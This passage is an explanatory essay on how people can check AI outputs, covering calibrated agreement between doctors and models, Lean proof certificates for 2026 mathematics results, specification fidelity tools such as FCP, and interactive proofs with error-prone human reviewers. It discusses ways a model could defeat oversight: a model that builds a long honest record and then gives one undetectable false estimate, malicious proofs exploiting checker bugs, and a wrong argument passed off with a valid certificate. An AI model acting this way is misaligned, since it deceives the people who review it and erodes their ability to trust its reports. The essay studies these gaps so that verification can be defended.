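The bounds are less generous than they sound once numbers are put in them. The last column of this table gives the order of magnitude of the number of past cases that the method of Collina and colleagues needs before its guarantee for numerical estimates applies. The formula is 1/(ε⁶δ³), leaving out a constant.

| ε and δ | Messages, numbers | Messages, actions | Past cases |
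|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 25 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 11 | 51,000 |

With ε and δ at 0.1, the two parties agree to within ten percentage points on 90% of patients, after up to a thousand messages about each. The doctor sends half of these, which at ten seconds each would take up to 83 minutes per patient. In practice, calibration is only approximate, which doubles the formal result's upper limit on messages. The settings in the bottom row require fewer messages, but agreement to within 30 points on 70% of patients is of little use in a clinic.

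These are worst cases, and the limit of a thousand messages is higher than necessary. The proof allows for an initial average squared error of 1, but a calibrated first estimate can't have an average squared error above 0.25, which cuts the limit to 250 messages. For an illness that affects one patient in ten, the initial error can't exceed 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the limit is 90 messages, which is still far more than a doctor would tolerate.

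A busy doctor can get more from the guarantee that average error never rises from one message to the next between conversation-calibrated parties. The parties can therefore stop after two or three messages and keep whatever accuracy they have gained, losing only the assurance that they will agree. If their estimates still differ by ten points or more in over a tenth of cases after 50 messages, the average squared error must already have fallen by about 0.05.

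### Agreement that leaves information unused

An agreed estimate may be no better than the first one. One open question listed in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) is when the estimate two people agree on is close to correct. If Alice sees one coin toss and Bob sees another, each will put the probability that the results differ at 50%, whatever they see. They agree immediately, and both are calibrated, but if either had told the other their result, the other would have known the answer for certain.

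Fast agreement can be a sign that people have shared too little. Aaronson constructed a case in which Alice and Bob need nearly 1/ε² messages to agree if they announce their honest estimates, because each announcement settles one disagreement and starts another. They can agree after one message each if they instead swap deliberately noisy versions of a few facts and leave most of their evidence unmentioned.

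A recommended action conveys less information than a probability. Suppose a drug is the right treatment only for patients who have at least one of two markers. 20% of patients have neither, and the other three combinations are equally common. Alice tests for one marker and Bob for the other. If Alice's marker is missing, the drug is still 57% likely to be right, so she recommends it whatever her test shows, and Bob learns nothing from her recommendation. If she sent a probability instead, it would be 100% or 57%, and Bob would know her test result.

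Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, extend this to a chain of evidence. There are three hidden bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. They have to choose between action 1 and action 0, and the probability that action 1 is correct is

0.50 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. The full formula gives 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so action 0 is the better choice. The conversation depends on what the parties send:

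| Message | Probability sent | Action sent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | 1 |
| Bob | 0.55 | 1 |
| Alice | 0.45 | 1 |

Alice knows b₁ but not b₂, so the last two terms average to zero for her and she sends 0.70. Bob infers that b₁ is +1, adds his own bit and sends 0.55. Only one combination of b₁ and b₂ gives 0.55, so Alice now knows b₂. She adds the last term and gets 0.45.

When they send actions, Alice's first message still reveals b₁. Bob's estimate is again 0.55, and he recommends action 1. He would also have recommended action 1 if his bit had been the opposite, because his estimate would then have been 0.85. Alice therefore learns nothing from his reply and repeats her recommendation. They have agreed on the wrong action, and further messages would not change it.

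Shi and colleagues show that this happens for a quarter of the possible bit patterns. The loss is small with these weights, because the better action in those cases has only a 55% chance of being correct. Over all patterns, the parties choose correctly 72.5% of the time when they exchange probabilities and 70% when they exchange actions. The example also helps in interpreting the lower bound for actions, since parties who exchange actions can agree sooner partly because they have less to agree on.

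### When the parties can pool everything

The chain works because its first term depends only on Alice's bit, so Bob can learn about that bit from her first estimate. Without that term, Alice would open with 50% and Bob would reply with 50%, as in the two-coin example.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a general condition. It compares the two parties with an imaginary forecaster who sees all the evidence and uses the best rule from some fixed class. The paper's *weak learning* condition requires that whenever such a joint rule can beat a constant guess, at least one party can also do better than that guess, even if only slightly, using only their own evidence. The condition fails for the two coins, where the joint rule is perfect but neither party alone can do better than 50%.

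The condition holds for rules that add up weighted pieces of evidence, as many medical risk scores do. Suppose the best joint score is *a* + *b*, where *a* comes from the doctor's evidence and *b* from the model's. If the score predicts the illness *y*, its covariance with *y* is positive. Since

cov(*a* + *b*, *y*) = cov(*a*, *y*) + cov(*b*, *y*)

at least one term on the right must be positive too, so one of the parties has evidence that is useful alone.

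Each party must also meet a requirement stronger than calibration. When the cases are grouped by the two latest estimates, no rule in a party's own class may predict better within any group than that party did. If both parties meet this requirement and the weak learning condition holds, then over a long run of cases their final estimates become essentially as accurate as the best joint rule. They reach this accuracy without the doctor seeing the model's data or the model receiving the doctor's observations. Collina and colleagues also prove that the weak learning condition is necessary for this kind of argument, because wherever it fails, both parties can do as well as their own evidence allows and still fall short of the joint rule.

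Conversation is also necessary. In one constructed case, no formula for combining the two parties' opening estimates can match the joint rule, even though all the best rules are simple weighted sums. A hospital that only averages the doctor's estimate with the model's may therefore lose information that a few replies would have recovered.

The guarantee is weak if even the best rule in the class predicts poorly. For the two coins, the best weighted sum gives 50%, and the parties match it without learning anything. The same problem can arise in medicine, where two drugs may each be safe alone but dangerous together. If the doctor knows about only one drug and the model has data on only the other, exchanging risk estimates could easily miss the danger, while exchanging the names of the drugs would reveal it.

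### Language models in half a maze

Shi and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on a six-by-six grid. Each of two AI agents saw a map with half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents exchanged messages before each move, and a maze counted as solved only if every move was correct.

In one set of experiments, the researchers trained small neural networks for the task. Over four rounds, the networks that sent probabilities solved more and more mazes, while those that sent actions did not improve. When the researchers distorted the probabilities by exaggerating the sender's confidence and pulling each estimate toward the previous one, performance collapsed. A correction that used both the current and previous estimates recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

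They also tried four general language models from OpenAI: GPT-5, two small versions of GPT-5.4 (mini and nano) and the older GPT-4.1-mini. None of them was among the strongest available by late 2026. Each attempted 30 mazes ten times. When the models stated their probabilities, three of the four did no better than when they sent actions, and GPT-4.1-mini did only slightly better. The researchers then used 100 other mazes to learn how each model's stated probabilities related to the correct moves, and used this to correct the messages. After four rounds, every model's success rate was at least double its rate with uncorrected probabilities.

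Part of that gain came from a simple pattern in the mazes rather than from subtle uncertainty. Every maze ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude fix that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right. This worked about as well as the full correction for GPT-5.4-nano, but for GPT-5 the full correction was slightly better after several rounds. This is the experiment's best evidence that a language model can use finer differences in probability.

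When two of the models sent their full responses, including their reasoning, they solved almost no mazes in any round, the worst result of any method. GPT-5.4-nano can solve more than 85% of such mazes when it sees the whole map, so poor reasoning about mazes alone does not explain the result. Shi and colleagues suggest that long, noisy messages are hard to use.

All the participants were models. People might do better with a partner's reasoning, since they can ask about the part they don't follow, or worse with a column of probabilities. Also, nobody had designed the full responses as explanations for a reader. The experiment does show that more detail can make a partner perform worse, as the long rule did for players in the island game.

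### Starting from different assumptions

Aumann and Aaronson assumed a common prior, which a doctor and a neural network are unlikely to have. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication it takes to agree without one. Nayebi considers *N* agents who must agree to within ε on *M* separate questions, such as how helpful, honest or harmless an AI system's answer is. He proves that in the worst case any protocol needs on the order of

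M N² log(1/ε) bits

however clever or rational the agents are.

This is no obstacle for a doctor and a model with one question. The formula gives 13 bits with ε at 0.1 and logarithms to base 2, before multiplying by the unknown constant. Ten agents with ten questions would need 250 times as many. Nayebi concludes that people who want AI systems to share their values should first settle on a short list of values.

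A stronger bound applies to a narrower class of protocols. The agents first work out a common prior by exchanging messages, and each bit they send can change the likelihood of what they believe only by a limited factor. They then need on the order of

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits

where *D* is the number of possible states of the world and ν, between 0 and 1, measures how far apart their priors are. Thirty yes-or-no findings about a patient allow 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. Even if ν is only 0.01, the term Dν is more than ten million.

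This doesn't contradict the thousand messages of Collina and colleagues, because their parties learn the true outcome of every case, while Nayebi's agents learn only from each other's messages. Both approaches have to deal with the missing common prior, and Collina and colleagues do it with records of past cases, up to a billion in the table above. This works well where outcomes are plentiful, as in routine laboratory testing. It isn't possible for questions whose answers nobody ever learns, such as whether an AI system has an aim that it has never acted on.

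Nayebi also estimates how many steps agents with limited computing power would need to reach agreement. In one example, they need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. That number is for a procedure that makes the agents almost indistinguishable from perfect reasoners. Ordinary people agree by cruder methods, so the figure is not an estimate of how long they would take.

### Can people be calibrated in conversation?

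Aumann doubted that people behave as his theorem describes. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities, and suggested that they may suspect each other of the systematic biases that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described. Tversky had also told him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think. A doctor who gives too little weight to a model's surprising estimate violates conversation calibration in this way.

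Even checking whether a doctor meets the condition takes a lot of data. If both parties round their estimates to the nearest ten percentage points, there are 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of estimates. Measuring the frequency of an illness to within ten points takes about 100 patients, so checking every pair for a single round of conversation takes about 12,000. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need more than two working years, and longer if some pairs are rare. Collina and colleagues accept a looser measure of calibration, which reduces the burden but doesn't remove it.

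Software could correct a doctor's estimates instead, as it corrected those of the language models. Shi and colleagues describe a distorted estimate with the formula

reported = ½ + *c*(belief − ½) + λ(previous estimate − ½)

Here *c* measures confidence, with values above 1 for overconfidence, and λ measures how far the speaker leans toward the other party. Suppose a doctor with *c* = 1.5 and λ = 0.25 believes that a patient has an 80% chance of being ill, after the model has said 30%. The doctor reports

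0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.90

A program with enough records would find that when the model estimates 30% and this doctor replies 90%, about 80% of the patients are ill. It could then pass 80% to the model. Shi and colleagues prove, for their chain of bits, that this kind of correction recovers the true estimate as long as different beliefs lead to different reports.

When the estimates come from people, that condition matters more than the size of the bias. The program can correct for a doctor who always exaggerates, but not for one who answers "50%" whenever a case is difficult. It also has to learn the doctor's habits from past estimates, and those habits might change once the doctor knows about the correction.

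### Is agreement a kind of checking?

A doctor who repeats every estimate from a calibrated model is perfectly conversation-calibrated. When the model outputs 30% and the doctor replies 30%, 30% of those patients are ill, as the condition requires. The two agree after one exchange on every patient, and the theorem holds because the result is no less accurate than the model's own estimate. But the doctor has checked nothing, and, as with RATIFY in PXP, the transcript would look the same if the doctor had examined each patient and reached the same estimate.

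Agreement is better evidence when the doctor's estimate is based on separate information. It then resembles reproducing a conclusion by a second method, but takes much less work. In the protocol of Collina and colleagues, the model gives its estimate first, which makes it easy for the doctor to copy. Because the condition is the same for both parties, a hospital could instead have doctors record an estimate before they see the model's.

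Numbers are less useful when the two parties disagree. If the model moves from 30% to 45% after hearing the doctor's 60%, the doctor can't tell which test result is holding the estimate down, or whether somebody entered that result for the wrong patient. An explanation might reveal such a mistake immediately. Collina and colleagues present exchanging predictions as an alternative to explanations, which have had mixed results in trials with people, but a hospital could use both. Doctors could exchange estimates with the model for every patient and ask for reasons only when a gap remains after a few messages.

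The guarantees also concern averages over many cases, and they assume that both parties take part in good faith. Suppose a model gives honest, calibrated estimates for 9,999 patients, then gives the next patient a false estimate of a 99% chance of an illness they don't have. The false estimate adds about 0.0001 to the average squared error. Nobody would notice it in the calibration records, and the other 9,999 cases would give a doctor good statistical grounds for accepting it.

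## Machine-checked certificates and the human-readable statement

A certificate supports a single conclusion and does not depend on the sender's track record. A false conclusion should fail the check no matter how many true ones came before it. Two mathematical results from 2026 show how different such checks can be. A person can check one with a few lines of arithmetic, while the other has a proof so long that people rely on a computer to check it.

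### Three points that land in the same place

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one point into another. Each such map has a *Jacobian determinant*, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can undo the first. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. It turns the point (x, y, z) into a point with these coordinates:

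- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo this, because it would have to send one point back to three. Anyone who can work with fractions can confirm it. At the second of the three points, xy is −3/2, so the first formula gives

(−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

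The determinant takes more algebra, but it comes to −2 everywhere.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For a general map of this degree, the determinant could contain about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which have to cancel. Tao thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to succeed.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, repeated the check with Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. They also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension but made no claim about two dimensions.

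### What a proof checker does

Some claims have no short evidence, such as a counterexample, that a person could check. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, in which a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of AI agents, with about 10,000 of them working at once, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language for formal proofs, and check it.

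The written version, OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, runs to more than 120 pages. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. They could have that confidence without reading the proof because of how Lean works:

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's language, where every term has an exact definition.
2. The prover writes a proof, usually as a series of high-level commands.
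3. Lean expands these commands into a *proof term*, which contains every logical step.
4. A small program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results.
5. On request, Lean lists the axioms that the proof assumes. An unfinished proof shows up here, because Lean treats each gap as an extra axiom.

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The proof can come from a careful mathematician or from thousands of agents guessing, because a mistake in the second or third step makes the kernel reject the result. The kernel is therefore sound against any prover, as long as its own code is correct.

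A dishonest prover could also tamper with the statement or with Lean itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and recommends Lean's *Comparator* program for high-risk cases. The person writes the statement in a "challenge" file, and the prover supplies a solution in a separate file. Comparator builds the solution in an isolated environment and confirms that it proves the same statement from the same definitions. It then checks the axioms and runs the proof through the kernel.

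Users still have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, Comparator, the isolated environment and the challenge file. In July 2026, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed a kernel bug that an OpenAI model had helped to find and that did not affect Comparator. Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) fixed a worse kernel bug, which let a malicious program prove any statement, even under Comparator.

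A false proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, passed both the official Lean kernel and a week-old version of a second, independent checker, according to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both. Independent checkers give good protection against accidents but less against a prover who looks for a weakness in each. The main bug could be reached only through code that bypassed Lean's usual checks, so an honest mistake would be unlikely to trigger it. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* reports that OpenAI's proof uses a later version of Lean and explains how anyone can repeat the check with Comparator.

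### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, points out that the usual checks leave open whether the statement is correct and how anyone knows. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, describe the problem using three objects. The *claim* is what the author states in words or formulas. The *artefact* is what the computer checks, such as a Lean theorem or a statistical script. The *verdict* is the computer's answer, such as "proof accepted". A good tool determines whether the verdict is right for the artefact, but a person has to determine whether the artefact matches the claim.

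The system was tried on the claim that the largest value of *x*e⁻ˣ, for *x* from 0 upwards, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five places, so the claim is false if its author meant exactly 37/100 and true if the author was rounding to two decimal places. The system wrote a separate artefact for each reading, and Lean disproved the first and proved the second. Both verdicts are correct, but only the author knows which reading was intended.

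Software can make such choices without notifying anyone. In one example that Eigner and colleagues cite, Lean assigns the value 0 to the lower bound of an empty set, so a statement about something that doesn't exist can look meaningful. Comparator's documentation describes a challenge that leaves a blank for whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and requires a proof that the hypothesis and the answer are equivalent. A prover can fill the blank with "the Riemann hypothesis". The proof is then trivial and the kernel accepts it, but it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

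The Navier–Stokes problem had a doubtful formal statement before OpenAI's proof. Vergo and Skrivan (2026) took part in a forum discussion of someone else's claimed solution, which relied on a mostly AI-generated statement of the problem. Skrivan thought this statement was wrong because it allowed cheating, for instance by choosing an empty domain.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found a different mismatch in OpenAI's work. A lemma in the written proof bounds the first *m* derivatives of one function using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean lemma needs *m* + 5, which makes it weaker. Another estimate differs between the two versions in both content and proof. The Lean check of the final theorem is still valid, but it doesn't verify the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written argument is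 wrong.

A small example shows how a wrong argument can acquire a valid certificate. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. GPT-6 Astra was given a "proof" of this that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would have thought the original argument was sound.

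### How often do formal statements drift?

Eigner and colleagues report individual cases but no overall rate. Besides the Navier–Stokes lemmas, they cite a 2026 project by Rammal and colleagues that translated 26 textbooks into Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking of whether the translations kept the original meaning, and the result contained many incorrectly formalised statements. The amount of material is growing quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, with Lean versions for about 42% of the main results.

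A Lean version leaves people much less to read. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes another release in which a reader can check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The release's files marked the statements as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed them but human peer review had not begun.

No program can take over this comparison completely, because none can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no program can answer in every case. A mathematician can still compare twelve statements with twelve sentences, and many such comparisons are easy.

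The best available figure comes from Shashank (2026), who, in *FCP*, had language models translate written requirements for four computer hardware designs into formal ones. All 98 translations were well formed, but only 44 matched the intended meaning. The rest had errors such as the wrong timing or a missing condition. Shashank had planted contradictions and ambiguities in the requirements, so the error rate would probably be lower for clearer texts.

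### A shop with two incompatible rules

FCP, the Formal Context Protocol, is an abstraction layer for specifications. It lets a person judge a formal statement through concrete examples instead of formulas. Shashank divides the work along the same line as Eigner and colleagues. *Conformance* means that the program satisfies the formal requirement, and software can often decide this. *Fidelity* means that the formal requirement says what the person meant. The protocol has five steps:

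1. A language model splits the request into separate requirements, each with a quotation from the original.
2. Two other models translate each requirement into a formal language. They see neither the program nor each other's work.
3. Ordinary software looks for requirements that conflict, for outputs that the request leaves open, and for cases where the two translations differ.
4. The software turns each problem into an example for the person to judge.
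5. It checks the program against the formal requirements and replays any failure on the program itself.

One request describes an online shop's checkout. Orders of $50 or more ship free, and a customer who puts something else in the cart must never end up paying less. Each rule sounds reasonable, but together they are impossible to satisfy:

- a $49.99 cart costs $49.99 + $4.99 shipping = $54.98
- a $50.00 cart costs $50.00 + $0 shipping = $50.00

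Adding one cent of goods to a $49.99 cart lowers the total charge by $4.98, and every cart from $45.02 to $49.99 costs more than a $50.00 cart. No program can follow both rules, so the owner has to decide which one to relax.

Shashank gave the request to three of Anthropic's Claude models. All three noticed the conflict but resolved it differently. Haiku's program charged $4.98 shipping on a $50.00 cart. Opus's reduced the fee as the cart approached $50, down to two cents at $49.98. Sonnet's followed the shipping rule and let the charge fall. Each model wrote between 134 and 745 tests, and each program passed its own tests because they reflected the same decision as the code.

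FCP found the two conflicting carts in about a minute or less, before any code existed. It produced three questions for the owner: which rule should give way, whether the $50 means the price before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent. If the owner lets the charge fall, FCP certifies Sonnet's program on all remaining requirements and flags the other two programs for breaking the shipping rule.

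### What the evaluation found

The full evaluation covered the four hardware designs and ten programming tasks, along with a prompt for an email and an AI agent. The table shows how many requirements were violated and how many of those each method wrongly certified.

| | Violated requirements | Certified by the models' own checks | Certified by FCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 244 | 56 | 0 |
| Programs | 33 | 33 | 3 |

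These figures measure soundness but not completeness. On correct hardware designs, FCP accepted only 31 of 104 formal requirements without sending them to a person, whereas accepting every requirement that passed a proof would have let through 92. The burden on the person can be heavy even for a small program. For a gift-card program, an automated version of the protocol asked 24 questions and certified seven requirements.

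The gift-card task also produced all three false certificates. A card could hold at most $500, and a load of $100 or more earned a $5 bonus. The literal wording of the request allowed a load of $495.01, even though the bonus would take the balance to $500.01. Both translators and all three programmers assumed the bonus counted toward the limit and rejected the load. The two translations agreed, so FCP had no disagreement to show anyone. Shashank then added another translator, which had to adopt the reading nobody had chosen. This removed the three false certificates but also held back 12 of 87 correct ones.

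The hardware results suggest that agreement between AI systems is some evidence of fidelity, although Eigner and colleagues say it never is. When two translators agreed, they were right in 9 of 11 cases, compared with 45% for single translations. That was not enough to justify skipping the question. All 45 disagreements revealed a real error, since two different readings can't both be the intended one.

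Shashank designed these tasks and planted the conflicts, and every model was a Claude model. The advantage was smaller on other people's problems. Of 80 short programming requests, 60 had changes that made them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. FCP finished reviewing 53 of these and raised a question backed by a formal result on 34. The same model without FCP, when told to ask questions before coding, asked questions on 56 of the 60. For short requests, FCP found no more problems than the model did when told to ask questions, though FCP could often support a question with a concrete case.

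### A checklist of doubtful steps

FCP requires a formal version of each requirement, but many requirements are hard to formalize. *Abductive Vibe Coding* (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, 2026) proposes a partly formal certificate for such cases. "Vibe coding" means having an AI model write a program from a description. In this method, the model also produces a tree of claims. The top claim is that the program does what the user asked. The smaller claims below it are supposed to imply it, and the tree continues down to claims that someone could check directly.

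Software then checks every inference and every bottom-level claim that it can. Whatever it can't check becomes a checklist for the user. If every item on the list is true, the program is adequate. The method treats the model's claims as guesses, so it doesn't depend on the model having knowledge.

In one example, a programmer named Alice wants software that flags bank accounts for possible money laundering. One requirement is that its explanations must not sound accusatory. "Accusatory" has no formal definition, but software can confirm that the program can print only seven phrases, so Alice only has to read those. Another requirement is that the scoring should follow good practice in the field. For this requirement, the checklist contains two questions for an expert: whether suitable weights and thresholds would be enough to show good practice, and whether the chosen numbers are suitable.

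The example also shows drift. Alice asked for a whole-number score, but the formal version allows any real number, and the program rounds to two decimal places. The checklist includes the step from her words to the formal version, so she has a chance to notice.

Even a short checklist can leave a lot of doubt. If Alice is 95% sure of each of seven independent items, the chance that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Murphy and colleagues describe work in progress and have not yet tested whether people go through such lists carefully.

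### Checked but not understood

Some researchers object that a result may be verified without anyone understanding it. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, call such results "rootless" because people can check them but find them hard to teach or extend. They quote the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, who says that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". They also report Tao's observation that people who obtain results by prompting an AI often can't answer questions or give talks about them, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow.

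The Jacobian counterexample started out as a calculation that proves the map works without suggesting why anyone would think of it. Tao's article explains much of the idea behind it. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, a small change to the pair moves the roots only slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to the linear polynomial. Multiplication can therefore be reversed near such a pair but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

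In this explanation, Tao restricts the multiplication to a three-dimensional set of pairs. He can verify by calculation that this set is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which combinations of variables appear in the map but leave its coefficients as an open problem.

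The usual reply is that checking and understanding are different goals, and the Jacobian case supports this. The counterexample was just as certain before Tao explained it, and once a result is verified, people can safely spend time explaining it. Eigner and colleagues similarly distinguish between checking whether a theorem is true and checking whether a written derivation is right. Both require a faithful formal statement, but the second also requires the formal proof to follow the derivation.

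The reply is weaker when people believe they are getting both. OpenAI's written proof is a plausible but not entirely faithful account of the proof Lean checked, so a student who works through it will learn an argument that differs in places. The written proof may be correct throughout, but the certificate can't show that.

Understanding also helps people notice when a specification is wrong, and they may lose that ability if they never use it. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which experienced endoscopists, once AI assistance had become routine, found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. The study did not measure skill in reading specifications, but that skill could well decline in the same way.

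### Diagnoses without a formal specification

A patient's illness has no complete formal specification. A program could prove that a set of test results meets the published criteria for a disease, but not that the results belong to the right patient or that the criteria fit an unusual case. Eigner and colleagues say their tools don't cover empirical claims like these, because such claims must be compared with data from the world. A certificate is still useful for the formal parts of a diagnosis, such as a dose calculation or a risk score.

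A person's intent is also hard to specify because the person may not have formed one for every case. If the shop's owner has never thought about a $49.99 cart, a formal statement has no intention to match, and the owner's answer to FCP's question about the cart helps create the specification. The same difficulty affects claims that an AI system has no harmful aim. Engineers can prove that a program blocks a particular action, but they have no agreed formal definition that covers every harmful aim.

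Engineers can specify that a control program must never open a valve above a certain pressure, and prove that it never does, assuming the pressure sensor works. At Three Mile Island, a light reported the command to close the relief valve, but the valve stayed open. A proof that the light reported the command correctly would have been valid, but it would not have shown whether the valve was closed.

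## Challenge and response with a human checker who makes mistakes

An *interactive proof* lets a weak verifier question a strong prover and gain confidence from the answers. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. The verifier picks questions at random, so the prover cannot prepare for them, whereas a verifier checks a certificate without asking its author anything.

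In a standard example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and a prover with normal sight claims that they differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. If the colours differ, the prover always answers correctly. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and has one chance in 1,024 of getting ten answers right in a row. Ten correct answers therefore give the verifier good grounds for believing that the colours differ, even without being able to see the difference.

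Adi Shamir later proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. The verifier in this theory is an algorithm that carries out every check perfectly, whereas a person might forget whether they had swapped the balls. Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to verifiers who make such mistakes. Their definitions of soundness and completeness also apply here.

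### What a passed check is worth

In this protocol, a language model makes a claim and a person reviews it. The claim and the records it refers to stay fixed. In each round, the person asks a question, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out a check. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim and the review ends. The person accepts the claim once the passed checks provide enough evidence, and rejects it if the allowed rounds run out first. Clarifying questions use up a round but provide no evidence.

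Two numbers describe each check:

- *q*, the **false-pass bound**, is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- *c*, the person's **reliability**, is the lowest probability that they carry it out correctly.

Both must hold no matter how the model answers. For the two balls, *q* is 1/2. If the verifier loses track of the swap one time in ten, *c* is 0.9.

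The check catches a false claim if the person carries it out correctly and the claim then fails, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). A false claim therefore passes with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

or 0.55 for the forgetful verifier. The formula makes the pessimistic assumption that a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong.

The person keeps a running evidence value that starts at 1. They divide it by 1 − *c*(1 − *q*) after each passed check and set it to zero after a failed one. They accept the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. If δ is 0.05, the threshold is 20. For the forgetful verifier, successive passes bring the value to 1.8, 3.3, 6.0, 10.9, 19.9 and 36.1, so the person accepts after the sixth pass.

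To see why this works, suppose that the claim is false and the current value is *M*. The next check takes the value to *M*/0.55 with probability at most 0.55, and to zero otherwise. The average of the two outcomes is at most

0.55 × *M*/0.55 + 0.45 × 0 = *M*

so the value does not rise on average, and its average over many reviews of false claims never exceeds the starting value of 1. If more than 5% of those reviews ended at 20 or above, they alone would push the average over 1. The person therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most 5%.

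The argument requires the bound of 0.55 to hold in each round, given everything that has happened so far, but the rounds don't have to be independent. As long as the bound holds, the model gains nothing by analyzing the earlier questions or changing its tactics.

A value of 20 does not mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are false. If the person accepts all 100 true claims and 5% of the false ones, 45 of the 145 accepted claims are false, or nearly a third.

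### Why longer reviews reject more true claims

Each added check gives a true claim another chance to fail. The model may cite the wrong record, or the person may misread the right one. If *a* is the lowest probability that an honest model answers adequately, a true claim passes *n* checks with probability at least

(*a* × *c*)ⁿ

With a perfect model and a person who is right 90% of the time, six checks guarantee only a 53% chance of acceptance.

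This bound is pessimistic in the opposite direction, because it assumes that every human mistake counts against a true claim. Together, the two bounds cover both a tired reviewer who passes everything, and so never rejects a true claim, and a suspicious one who fails everything, and so never accepts a false one. The combined figures can therefore look worse than any real person's record.

The limit on false acceptances sets a minimum length for the review, and the limit on false rejections sets a maximum. In one example, Zhang and colleagues allow a 10% risk of accepting a false claim and a 20% risk of rejecting a true one. They set *q* at 0.2. The person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points each round because of fatigue. Any length from 2 to 11 checks meets both targets. With less reliable people or weaker checks, the minimum can exceed the maximum, and then no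 length is certain to meet both targets.

### A schedule and a matrix

Suppose a model wrote the conference schedule that the organiser checks by random draws. The schedule breaks one of 20 requirements because Lee, a speaker, has a keynote until 10:30 and a panel at 10:15. Each draw has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict, so *q* is 0.95.

| | Schedule | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass bound *q* | 0.95 | 0.5 |
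| Checks needed if *c* = 1 | 59 | 5 |
| Checks needed if *c* = 0.9 | 66 | 6 |
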